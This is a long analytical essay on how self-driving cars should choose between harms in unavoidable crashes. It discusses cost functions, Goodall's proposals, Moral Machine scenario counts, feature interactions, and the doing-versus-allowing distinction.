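# Writing decision rules for self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents

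## What an accident decision rule must do

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes without a person's help. Several companies build such cars, and some already run them as taxis. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has passed 200 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Even a faultless self-driving car will sometimes crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall describes a car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by queued vehicles, when a distracted truck driver is about to hit it from behind. The car could not escape even with perfect sensors and instant reactions.

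A human driver in an unavoidable accident decides on the spot, badly and under stress. Goodall points out that software is different because a programmer worked out how the car would crash months or years earlier. Here, a car's specification means everything that designers fix in advance and that determines which manoeuvre the car chooses. It may consist of written rules, numerical weights, a trained neural network or some mixture. Designers can only write or train a finite specification, but the accidents it may have to deal with are too many to list. The subject here is whether it can cope with them.

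### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning collect raw data. Localisation matches the data to a map to work out where the car is. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and finds their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory for the car, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

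A self-driving car chooses between harms in its planning step. Many planners pick the trajectory that scores lowest on a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for such things as danger and delay. The designer's priorities enter through this formula. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner whose formula could count the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated traffic scenarios, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the car's risk by roughly 7 to 9% and lowered the risk to other road users by between 8 and 22%. The scenarios were merges and turns rather than fatal dilemmas, but the shift in risk came only from changing a term in the formula.

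The planner relies on outputs from perception and prediction, which are never certain. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The decision rule must use probabilities like these to determine whether the car should change lanes.

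Newer systems blur the chain. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such networks still leave a place for a decision rule. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that trajectories have become the dominant output in research on these systems, partly because other software can check a trajectory for collisions and score it. The priorities are now in the training signals and scoring functions, so the people who choose the rewards help set them, even though nobody writes down whom to spare.

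Waymo's own cars fall between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths, and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. That layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop when a path risks a collision. If every path risks a collision, a check that can only reject would reject them all while the car kept moving. The car therefore also needs a way to rank the bad paths, and neither of Waymo's posts describes one.

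### Two pedestrians and no brakes

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible future path ends in a collision. Goodall takes the term from the work of Fraichard and Asama. It includes even minor collisions, such as rolling gently into a traffic cone. In an unavoidable-harm scenario, every manoeuvre open to the car harms or seriously endangers someone.

In one example of an unavoidable accident, a self-driving car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h in the left lane of a one-way street. The left lane is for traffic going straight on, and the right lane is for traffic turning off. A pedestrian crossing spans both lanes, with a concrete island between them and a separate signal for each half. The car has a green light, but its brakes fail 20 metres before the crossing, which it will reach in about a second and a half. Directly ahead, a pedestrian is crossing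 against the light. In the right lane, where cars have a red light, another pedestrian is crossing legally. Parked trucks line the left kerb. The car can stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian crossing on red, swerve right and hit the one crossing on green, or run into the island or the trucks and perhaps kill its passenger.

The brake failure in the example rules out the obvious answer. One can doubt that such cases happen often and still find the example useful. Goodall thinks research may start with such examples but should not end there, and sees at least two uses for them. They bring out people's intuitions about right and wrong, and they let a designer quickly check a proposed strategy for unintended behaviour.

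The example descends from the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. She asked why we would have him steer towards the one man, yet would be appalled at a judge who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Her answer was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would be injuring one man to help others. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) added failed brakes and then gave the decision to a bystander at a switch, who would kill nobody by doing nothing. Strictly, the trolley problem is her question of why this bystander may turn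 the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to save five patients with his organs. Both philosophers wanted to explain why we judge two cases differently, whereas a car designer needs a policy for cases in which nobody has a firm judgement.

### Coverage, acceptability, applicability

People may call a decision rule inadequate for different reasons. It may give no answer in some scenarios (a failure of coverage), give an answer that nobody could defend morally or legally (a failure of acceptability), or depend on facts that the car cannot establish in time (a failure of applicability). A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

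The rule "always brake in lane" covers every scenario, since the car can always hold its lane and send the brake command. It is also easy to apply, because it requires almost no information about who is standing where. Davnall (2019) defends the rule in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* with an argument about tyre grip. If the obstacle is already inside the car's stopping distance, any swerve that misses it must be sharp for the speed, and a sharp swerve may make the car lose its grip on the road. In a place so crowded that every path hits something, a car out of control is worse than a controlled stop. To justify swerving anyway, the software would need detailed information about what it would hit instead, and Davnall argues that for practical purposes it will not have it. Google engineer Andrew Chatham similarly says in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated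 Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'", since the system's information is most reliable for what lies directly ahead and its control is most precise when it brakes.

This argument is strong for a car with working brakes and no other vehicle involved. Davnall limits it to those conditions and sets brake failure aside as rare and usually predictable. At the crossing, its main premise fails, because the car cannot make a controlled stop. "Always brake in lane" would still have the car stay in lane and hit the pedestrian who is crossing on red. Some people would accept that. But suppose five children were on the crossing ahead, walking on green after the car's own light had changed, and the island were replaced with a soft barrier that would break the passenger's wrist. The rule would still keep the car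 in lane, and it is hard to imagine who would defend that.

"Spare the innocent" is at least a respectable principle, but a car cannot reliably tell who is innocent. Its cameras may pick up the colour of the signal and a figure walking, but they will not show whether the person crossing on red is reckless, is a small child following a ball, or cannot see the signal. A designer could make the rule usable by replacing "innocent" with "crossing on green", but that would be a different rule and would need its own justification. "Spare the innocent" also does not determine which manoeuvre the car should make if both pedestrians have a green light.

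A decision rule may be unable to use a fact that the car could work out in principle, because the car has to act within a second and a half. For example, Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret a scene with the kind of general knowledge a chatbot has, for odd situations such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. But the company reports that these models are too slow for real-time control, and it leaves instant reactions to faster components.

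### Why the number of cases settles less than it seems to

Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of driving scenarios "effectively unbounded" and conclude that hand-coding a rule for every edge case is impractical. Waymo likewise says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. Both are right, which rules out a lookup table that lists each scenario with its answer. A finite specification could still be enough if it gives a general method. Long multiplication, for example, fits on half a page and works for any two whole numbers, including pairs that no printed multiplication table contains.

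The same holds for accidents. Write $M(s)$ for the manoeuvres the planner is considering in scenario $s$, and suppose there are finitely many of them and at least one. Let $c(m,s)$ be any formula that gives each manoeuvre a number. The rule is then

$$\text{choose the } m \in M(s) \text{ with the lowest } c(m,s); \text{ if several tie, choose the leftmost.}$$

A finite, non-empty set of numbers always has a smallest member, so this one line gives an answer in every scenario, however many there are. The only condition is that $c$ must have a value for every manoeuvre, and designers can secure that by choosing quantities the car can always estimate and a default value for when it cannot. Goodall made a related point in 2016 in favour of risk management, which multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability: it "always recommends an action", if only to hold course. A car that follows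 several separate rules may find them in conflict, and if it simply stops, that can be dangerous on a fast road. (Separate rules can escape this as well. They need an order of priority, or a final clause for everything else.)

Coverage is therefore easy to achieve. The formula above would still have it if $c$ were the number of people the car does not hit. The endless supply of scenarios makes acceptability harder to ensure, because a general rule will give answers in situations its designers never pictured, and they can inspect only a limited number of its answers beforehand.

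### Goodall's three phases

Goodall's paper on crash decisions was an early attempt to work with incomplete rules. He thought hand-written rules would fall short for several reasons, only some of which concern the number of cases.

Computers take instructions literally. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A car that obeyed it literally might refuse to brake hard, because braking gives the passengers whiplash, or might never leave the driveway. Programmers can add exceptions, but new road designs and freak accidents will keep requiring more. Goodall doubted that anyone has the moral authority to supply all the answers. In one of his examples, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge, and he asks whether it matters if the bus is empty or has one passenger or three, and whether they are children.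 Traffic law does not supply all the answers either. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) borrows the example of a branch lying across the road. A sensible driver crosses the double yellow line to get round it, while a car that strictly follows the law waits until somebody clears the branch away. To write the exception, a programmer would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can never identify objects with complete certainty.

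He therefore proposed to proceed in phases. The first, which he thought feasible with 2014 technology, would use explicit rules to minimise overall damage. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on the rules in public, starting with uncontroversial ones: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. A numerical safety measure would decide between options that the rules ranked equally. If the rules conflicted or did not cover a situation, the car should "brake and evade". A default must be specific enough to select a manoeuvre. This one nominally covers every remaining case, but it does not select a manoeuvre at the crossing, where the brakes have failed and every evasion hits someone or something.

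Next, people would score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and a neural network would learn from the scores. The explicit rules would remain as limits, and the network would handle cases the rules don't settle. Goodall had in mind machine translation, where programs that learned from examples had overtaken those that followed experts' rules. He wanted scores, not just recordings of what drivers do, because a frightened driver may push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, which few people would call ethical. The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, later collected tens of millions of judgements on self-driving car dilemmas.

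A trained network produces an output for any input, so coverage is no longer a problem, but applicability is, and Goodall says little about it. Someone who studies a recording at leisure may be reacting to a pedestrian's age or expression, which the car might never register. Guan and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary driving research, where a simulated expert with perfect information can be a poor teacher for a car that has only its cameras. The scores would have to be based on what the car could have known.

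In the last phase, software would extract approximate rules from the network and put them into plain language, so that investigators could find out why a car behaved as it did and correct it. Goodall conceded that rules could not accurately describe some decisions. He still wanted the explanations, partly because a manufacturer has an incentive to favour the people who buy its cars and could hide that preference in a neural network, where people could discover it only from years of crash statistics.

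## How many accident scenarios there are

People who say there are too many possible accidents to list seldom give a number. The number can be calculated for one simplified world, the Moral Machine, because a program generated its dilemmas and the designers published the program's rules. Visitors to the website, which opened in June 2016, saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In each outcome, one group of characters died and another lived. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 types: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female athletes, executives and doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

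The counting rules are in the supplementary information to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each, and the thirteenth compared two random groups.

### Counting the dilemmas

Take the contrast between species. The program picks a group size $i$ from one to five, the same for both sides, and fills one side with pets and the other with humans. Order within a group is irrelevant and a type may appear more than once, so $n$ types yield $\binom{n+i-1}{i}$ different groups of size $i$. With two a side there are 3 groups of pets (two dogs, two cats, or one of each) and 171 groups of humans from the 18 human types. Any pet group can face any human group, which makes 513 pairings. Over all five sizes the sum is

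$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\binom{i+1}{i}\binom{i+17}{i}=36+513+4{,}560+29{,}925+158{,}004=193{,}038.$$

The gender contrast has far fewer scenarios because each female character faces her male counterpart, so the characters on one side determine those on the other. Age and fitness work in a similar way. The "more versus fewer" contrast produces most of the total because both sides start with the same characters and one side then receives extra ones of any type.

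Each pairing comes in 18 versions (2 × 3 × 3). Either group may be the one that dies if the car stays on course, which gives two options. The first group may be passengers and the second pedestrians, the reverse, or both may be pedestrians, which gives three. There may also be no pedestrian signal, a signal that makes a given group's crossing legal, or one that makes it illegal, which gives another three.

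| Contrast | Pairings, as published | Times 18 | Average judgements per dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets or humans | 193,038 | 3,474,684 | 1.8 |
| Lower or higher social value | 58,547 | 1,053,846 | 5.8 |
| Female or male | 791 | 14,238 | 428 |
| Younger or older | 461 | 8,298 | 734 |
| Less fit or fitter | 461 | 8,298 | 734 |
| More or fewer characters | 1,168,629 | 21,035,322 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,421,927 | 25,594,686 | 1.4 |

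Some of the published figures are wrong. Awad and colleagues give 14,102,512,516 pairings for the fully random dilemmas, but their formula, $\left[\binom{x+4}{5}-1\right]^2$ with $x=21$ (the 20 types plus an empty place), gives $53{,}129^2 = 2{,}822{,}690{,}641$. The formula gives the printed number when $x=25$, so perhaps that number dates from a longer list of characters.

Two smaller errors affect the table. The social-value formula counts some dilemmas more than once. For example, if a criminal and a woman are on one side and a male doctor and a female executive are on the other, it counts the dilemma once with the criminal paired with the doctor and again with the criminal paired with the executive, though the picture on the screen is the same. Without the repeats there are 27,796 pairings. The "more versus fewer" formula wrongly includes 53,129 pairings in which neither side has an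 extra character, and the correct figure is 1,115,500. The corrected total is 24,084,846 dilemmas instead of 25,594,686, which doesn't affect anything that follows.

### Forty million judgements, spread thin

The last column of the table shows how the survey's 39.61 million decisions would be divided if each contrast received its 2/13 share, about 6.09 million decisions, and the program spread each share evenly. The sample sizes that Awad and colleagues report for one, two, three and four extra characters are good evidence for the first assumption, since they add up to 6.09 million.

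The second assumption is false. The program gave every group size from one to five the same chance, though there are many more large groups than small ones, and it showed dilemmas without a signal more often than the others. In the gender contrast, the 126 one-a-side dilemmas therefore averaged about 9,700 judgements each, and the 8,316 five-a-side dilemmas about 150. This also undercuts the paper's claim that a user is extremely unlikely to meet the same dilemma twice, however many they answer. Someone who played fifty sessions would get about twenty one-a-side gender dilemmas, drawn from only 126, so a repeat would be likely. However the judgements were spread, 6.09 million decisions could not cover 20 million "more versus fewer" dilemmas, so at least 70% of those were never judged.

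A lookup table for this world would be hard to fill in. Collecting a hundred judgements for each of the 25.6 million dilemmas would take 2.6 billion decisions, about 65 times as many as one of the largest moral surveys ever run collected. Storing the table would be easy, because at one bit per answer, stay or swerve, it would take up 3.2 megabytes, less than many photographs.

Even a table entry based on many responses may not give a sensible answer. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to run over four people and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The paper attributes the result to noise. I think a fault in the data is more likely than an unusual sample, because chance could hardly produce such a gap among 649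 people. Whatever the cause, a table that copied the majority choice in each entry would have the car kill four people to spare the animals.

### What the generator leaves out

The Moral Machine's dilemmas are much simpler than real driving. The car recognises every character and predicts every death with certainty, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. Adding the missing features makes the number of scenarios grow quickly. The count here starts from the 2.8 billion random pairings, before the factor of 18 is applied.

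The dilemmas people judged always ended in death. If each character could be injured instead, the count would rise as if the list of types had doubled from 20 to 40, giving about 1.5 trillion pairings. Adding a third manoeuvre that harms a third group multiplies the original 2.8 billion by 53,129, for a total of about 150 trillion. The crossing with the failed brakes already had four options. The survey also simplifies age into children, adults and the elderly. If groups are described only by sex and age in whole years from 0 to 99, there are 2.9 billion possible groups on one side of the dilemma alone.

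Speed and probability vary continuously, so a table of every scenario would need infinitely many rows. For example, there are infinitely many probabilities between a 70% and a 71% chance of hitting someone.

A car's digital sensors can receive only finitely many inputs, but there are still far too many to list an action for each. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, works out the size of a table that lists an action for every possible stream of images from one modest camera, at about 27 megabytes per second. For the second and a half before the car reaches the crossing, the number of rows would have about 100 million digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

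A table can't list every accident scenario separately, even if its designer rounds speed to the nearest 10 km/h and probabilities to the nearest tenth. Thirty quantities with ten values each still make $10^{30}$ rows. If the designer rounds coarsely enough to get a usable table, each row covers an endless range of different accidents. Such a table is a set of general rules, and its designer has to defend treating all the accidents in a row alike.

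### Many cases, few rules

A few rules can cover many cases, as they do in long multiplication. In 1989 *AI Magazine* printed a dispute about whether this holds for robots. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued against giving a robot a ready-made action for every situation. With $n$ yes/no sensors there are $2^n$ situations. If the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are $2^{2^n}$ possible policies, since each situation can get either answer. Ten sensors make 1,024 situations and more than $10^{308}$ policies. There are only $2^b$ descriptions of $b$ bits, so nearly all policies need a description about as long as the full table of 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Ginsberg counted logic gates instead of bits and concluded that the circuit needed to carry out a policy must in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors.

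Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, accepted the arithmetic but argued that it concerns arbitrary policies, whereas real tasks are not arbitrary. Ginsberg's example was stacking labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which seems to require specifying an action for every arrangement of the blocks. Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copied a stack of blocks in a world of 45 blocks with about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Its decision-making part had 152 logic gates and acted correctly in every arrangement. It could be so small because it ignored nearly everything about the arrangement. To dig out a block, for example, it moved whatever lay on top to the table without identifying it.

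Chapman's example makes the rule look a little simpler than it is. The 152 gates relied on a separate visual system to find blocks and report their labels, and that system read the blocks' positions from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. Likewise, "hit as few people as possible" fits on one line only because perception software has already turned millions of pixels into a count of people.

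Short rules are easy to write for the Moral Machine survey. One model that Agrawal and colleagues tested has 22 numbers: a value for each of the 20 character types, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. These are enough to choose an outcome in every dilemma between two groups of pedestrians. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes any outcome in the survey with 23 features. Whether such short rules give acceptable answers depends on how far the features can be weighed one at a time.

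### Interactions

Suppose a rule gives a penalty of 10 for hitting an adult who is crossing on green. It subtracts 3 if the person is crossing on red and adds 4 if the person is a child. The penalty for hitting a child crossing on red is then $10-3+4=11$. Many people would object that a small child is not to blame for crossing on red, so the penalty should be the full 14. If they are right, crossing on red should lower the penalty for an adult but not for a child. This is called an interaction, which means that the weight of one feature depends on the value of another. To include it, the rule needs an extra term that adds 3 back only for children crossing on red.

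Agrawal and colleagues found that respondents to the survey made a similar distinction and were more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children and an adult crossing illegally together.

One extra number does no harm, but there could be many of them. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) describes the case of three yes/no features, which combine in eight ways. Three separate effects, three interactions between pairs, one interaction among all three and a starting value make eight numbers, as many as a table of the eight combinations would hold. In general, $n$ yes/no features need $n+1$ numbers if none of them interact and $2^n$ if all of them may. For 20 features, that is 21 numbers versus 1,048,576. If only pairs interact, 211 are enough.

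So interactions can bring back the lookup table that a short rule was supposed to replace. Some also defeat weighing altogether, as this example shows. Two cars are heading straight for each other, and each will swerve to its own right or its own left. If both go right or both go left, they pass safely. If one goes right and the other left, they end up on the same side of the road and collide, so the car should also brake hard. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first car goes right and $-1$ if it goes left, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second. A weighing rule brakes when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2\ge 0$. In the two safe cases it must not brake, which requires

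$$w_1+w_2<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1-w_2<0.$$

Adding these gives $0<0$, so no weights work. Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't help either, because the safe cases then require it to be positive and the dangerous ones require it to be zero or less. The proof comes from Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, which uses the example of a bomb that goes off if its two switches are in opposite positions.

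Such interactions are easy to miss in survey data. In the head-on example, going right causes a collision half the time and prevents one half the time, so its average effect is zero even though it matters in every case. The Moral Machine varies many features at once, and *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that in surveys of this kind, a small average effect does not show that a feature has little influence.

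A designer can often avoid this problem by choosing better features. For example, "the two paths cross" replaces both swerves, so braking depends on one fact. Keeling grants that defenders of weighing can answer the bomb example the same way, since the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off. But somebody has to think of the new feature, and the car has to be able to detect it. "Old enough to know better" would deal with the child on red, but the car would have to estimate that from height and gait on camera.

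Moral philosophers disagree about how common interactions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Shelly Kagan objected to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. In some pairs of cases killing looks far worse than letting die, and in others the two look equal, which is hard to explain if the difference always adds the same moral weight. Kagan also asked why the contributions should add up rather than, say, multiply. Frances Kamm also rejects the assumption and defends a "Principle of Contextual Interaction".

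Software testers face a similar problem, and their experience is fairly encouraging. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two conditions cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve no more than six. A designer who knew that moral exceptions involved at most three features could check a rule with 20 yes/no features using a few dozen well-chosen scenarios. There are 9,120 ways to set three of the 20 features, but each scenario covers 1,140 of them. However, we can't assume that moral exceptions are limited in the same way. Programmers probably write few instructions that depend on six conditions at once, but nothing comparable limits how many circumstances can affect who should be hit.

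## How to tell action from omission in a moving car

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A rule based only on who gets hurt, and how badly, ignores this distinction.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates the difference between action and omission with Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In the other case, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In both cases, Victor will die unless Bob gives up his own life. Yet it seems permissible for Bob to drive on in the second case but not to push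 the boulder in the first.

On Woollard's account, a person does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm, as when Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls into Victor. In the second case, Bob is connected with the death only because his car was not in the way. This is a negative fact about Bob's own property, so it breaks the chain.

Movement is therefore a poor test of whether a car does harm or only allows it. In Goodall's example, a truck is about to hit a car from behind at a traffic light. Suppose there are also children on the crossing in front. If the car drives off to avoid being hit, the truck carries on and hits the children. The car has moved, but on Woollard's account it has probably only allowed the harm, because all it did was get out of the truck's way. She also describes the reverse, in which a car skids towards a pedestrian and the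 driver is too scared to steer. The driver does nothing, but we would still say the driver did the harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

Thomson took the same view of a driver with failed brakes. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) quotes her 2008 example, in which five people are on the street ahead and the driver can steer right and kill one person, or left and kill himself. Thomson argued that if he just takes his hands off the wheel, he kills the five and cannot plausibly say that he let them die.

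If the same holds for a self-driving car, then whenever the car itself would hit people, every available manoeuvre does harm. Foot advised injuring as few people as possible in that situation. The distinction would matter only when the danger comes from something else and the car could prevent the harm. Woollard discusses Geoff Keeling's example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake.

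Other people think that in the failed-brakes case, staying in the lane allows an accident to continue, while swerving means choosing a new victim. On that view, the car should stay in its lane and hit two people, perhaps even five, rather than swerve and hit one.

### Harm as a means

The doctrine of double effect draws a separate distinction, between intending a death and foreseeing it as a side effect. It holds that intending someone's death is wrong even as a means of saving more people, but that saving more people can outweigh a death that is only foreseen. If a car swerves away from five pedestrians and hits one, hitting that person is not a means of saving the five, because the swerve would have worked just as well with nobody in that lane.

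Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a case devised by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair in which saving the others depends on using the victim. An empty self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to send a very small self-driving car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair would allow a runaway car to be steered towards fewer people, but they would not allow the small car to be used to stop it.

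A planner could test whether harm to a person is a means or a side effect by removing that person from its simulation of the scene and running the manoeuvre again. The harm was a side effect if everyone else does as well as before, and the person was a means if the manoeuvre no longer saves the others. When a car rams an occupied vehicle to lose speed before a crossing, the test would count the occupant as a means only if the software removed the vehicle too, because hitting the vehicle is what slows the car. Woollard raises the same difficulty with a bystander inside a heavy metal sphere that somebody pushes in front of the trolley.

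Philosophers disagree about how much the doctrine explains. Foot objected that some side effects are forbidden too. For example, a doctor may not use a gas that saves five patients if it will also kill a bystander who cannot be moved. Kamm argues that Foot's own position is incomplete. A trolley driver who is about to kill five people may steer towards one, but he may not press a button that topples a man off a bridge to block the trolley, even though he would then kill one person instead of five. If Kamm is right, "harm the fewest" is incomplete even where every option does harm, and the specification would also need to list methods the car may not use.

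### Choosing a baseline

Before software can classify a manoeuvre as an action, somebody has to specify the baseline trajectory, the path that counts as doing nothing. A trolley's rails determine where it will go if nobody intervenes, but a car has no such default path. Its planner compares many trajectories, each made up of steering and speed commands, and may choose a new one ten times a second. Holding the wheel still is also a command, and on a bend it would take the car off the road.

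The simplest baseline for omission is staying in lane at the current speed. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines the car's path this way, following the curve of the road. A second baseline is staying in lane and braking as hard as possible, and Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in crashes. If a motorcyclist close behind runs into the braking car, the car acted under the first baseline but did nothing under the second. A third baseline is continuing the plan the car had before the emergency.

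Suppose that a second before its brakes failed, the car had begun to move from the left lane to the right and was going to stop at the crossing. It is still mostly in the left lane, and one pedestrian is ahead in each lane. It can finish the lane change and hit the pedestrian on the right, or steer back and hit the one on the left.

| Manoeuvre | Baseline: stay in lane | Baseline: brake fully in lane | Baseline: continue the last plan |
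|---|---|---|---|
| Finish moving right | Action | Action | Omission |
| Steer back to the left | Omission | Omission | Action |

The first two columns agree because the brakes do not work. The third column reverses them, although the car, street and pedestrians are the same.

Suppose each death carries a penalty of 1, and a death that the car causes by leaving its baseline carries a penalty of $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is how much worse it is to kill by acting. With one pedestrian in each lane, the choice of baseline decides who dies whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. Suppose instead that there are five people in the left lane. If the baseline is to stay in lane, steering back has a penalty of 5 and finishing the move has a penalty of $1+\lambda$, so the car goes right only if $\lambda<4$. If the baseline is the last plan, steering back has a penalty of $5(1+\lambda)$ and finishing the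 move has a penalty of 1, so the car always goes right. When the numbers of people differ widely, the choice of baseline therefore has little effect if the designer gives the distinction a small weight, but it does matter if the designer thinks killing is five times as bad as letting die.

The last plan is a poor baseline for software that keeps replanning. Once the planner has chosen to swerve, the swerve becomes the last plan, and a tenth of a second later continuing it counts as doing nothing. The car could also drift through a series of small changes. At ten plans a second, it makes about 14 between the brake failure and the crossing. If each plan shifts the path 20 centimetres to the right of the one before, the car moves 2.8 metres, most of a lane's width, without ever departing far from its last plan. A designer can prevent this by keeping the plan from the moment the emergency began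 as the baseline, but the software must then identify that moment, which is difficult because the estimated risk of a collision often rises gradually.

Another advantage of staying in lane is that other people can see the lane. Lawlor imagines a woman who runs across the road in front of a car and correctly judges that she will clear its lane in time. Five friends follow her too late. If the car swerves to save the five, it kills her. He argues that cars that swerve to reduce casualties give careless people the power to endanger others. He concludes that a car should not swerve if that would put someone else at risk, even if we think it right to divert the trolley.

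Lawlor's argument does not depend on whether staying in lane is an omission. Someone who agrees with Thomson that the car kills either way could still want cars to stay in lane, so that people outside the lane know they are safe. This seems a better reason than the claim that the car is doing nothing, which is hard to believe because the car is still steering.

### When designers choose every response

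Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that people make the morally important decisions, because they settle how the car will respond long before any crash, and that the car only implements those decisions.

This suggests an argument against distinguishing action from omission at all. An engineer who specifies "stay in lane" chooses the car's response as deliberately as one who specifies "swerve", so neither is merely failing to step in. Both decide in advance whom the car will hit, so they might as well choose the policy under which the fewest people die. Nyholm and Smids do not go that far, though they mention that minimising expected deaths can seem easier to justify as a policy made in advance than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency.

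Warren Quinn's work, which Woollard discusses, gives the argument some support. Quinn described a person on a train heading to rescue five people who sees someone trapped on the track. The person could stop the train, but would then arrive too late to save the five. Quinn held that letting the train run on counts as doing harm, because the person controls the train and intends it to continue. The same could be said of an engineer who programs the car to stay in its lane. Woollard doubts that control and intention are enough. If a log is rolling towards your enemy and you are glad to let it hit him when you could easily block it, you have both control and intention, but you still only allow the harm.

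Woollard's own reply starts with a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard says it must stop, and that an ethics permitting anything else would be "utterly implausible". If there were two dying patients in the car, a policy of minimising deaths would have it drive over the pedestrian. This is a serious objection to the argument, because the engineers chose the response in advance here too, and that doesn't make it acceptable. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts a similar case that Kamm imagined in 1996. Her ambulance had to be programmed either always to put speed first, even if it meant crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so, and she asked whether the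 first program could ever be justified.

Woollard thinks that programming changes part of the distinction. People have a claim against being run over because their bodies are their own, and this remains true when software is steering. People may let others die because their own bodies and lives belong to them, and others cannot demand them. This is why Bob may drive past Victor. An empty car has no such claim to its own body, and programming it to help is no harder on the engineers than programming it not to. Society could therefore require an empty car to block a rolling boulder even if this would destroy the car, though it could not require the same of Bob. When the car has passengers, Woollard asks whether it may put them at risk to save someone else, which brings in the ideas behind double effect.

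So the argument from advance choice fails as a general argument, but it does show that a manufacturer cannot defend a car that let someone die by citing the burden that helping would have placed on the car.

Kamm's trolley cases offer another way to think about manufacturers. She imagines a driver who has been thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. If he did nothing at that moment, he would only be letting five people die, yet she believes he may turn the trolley towards one person. Foot's proposal forbids this, but Kamm suggests a small revision that would allow it. Under the revised rule, nobody may kill one person merely to avoid letting others die, but someone may kill to avoid becoming the killer of others. By that rule, a company that puts a car on the road is more like this driver than like a passing stranger. In later work that Nyholm describes, Kamm warns against applying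 trolley verdicts directly to traffic, because trolley cases assume that everyone in danger is equally innocent.

### What people accept

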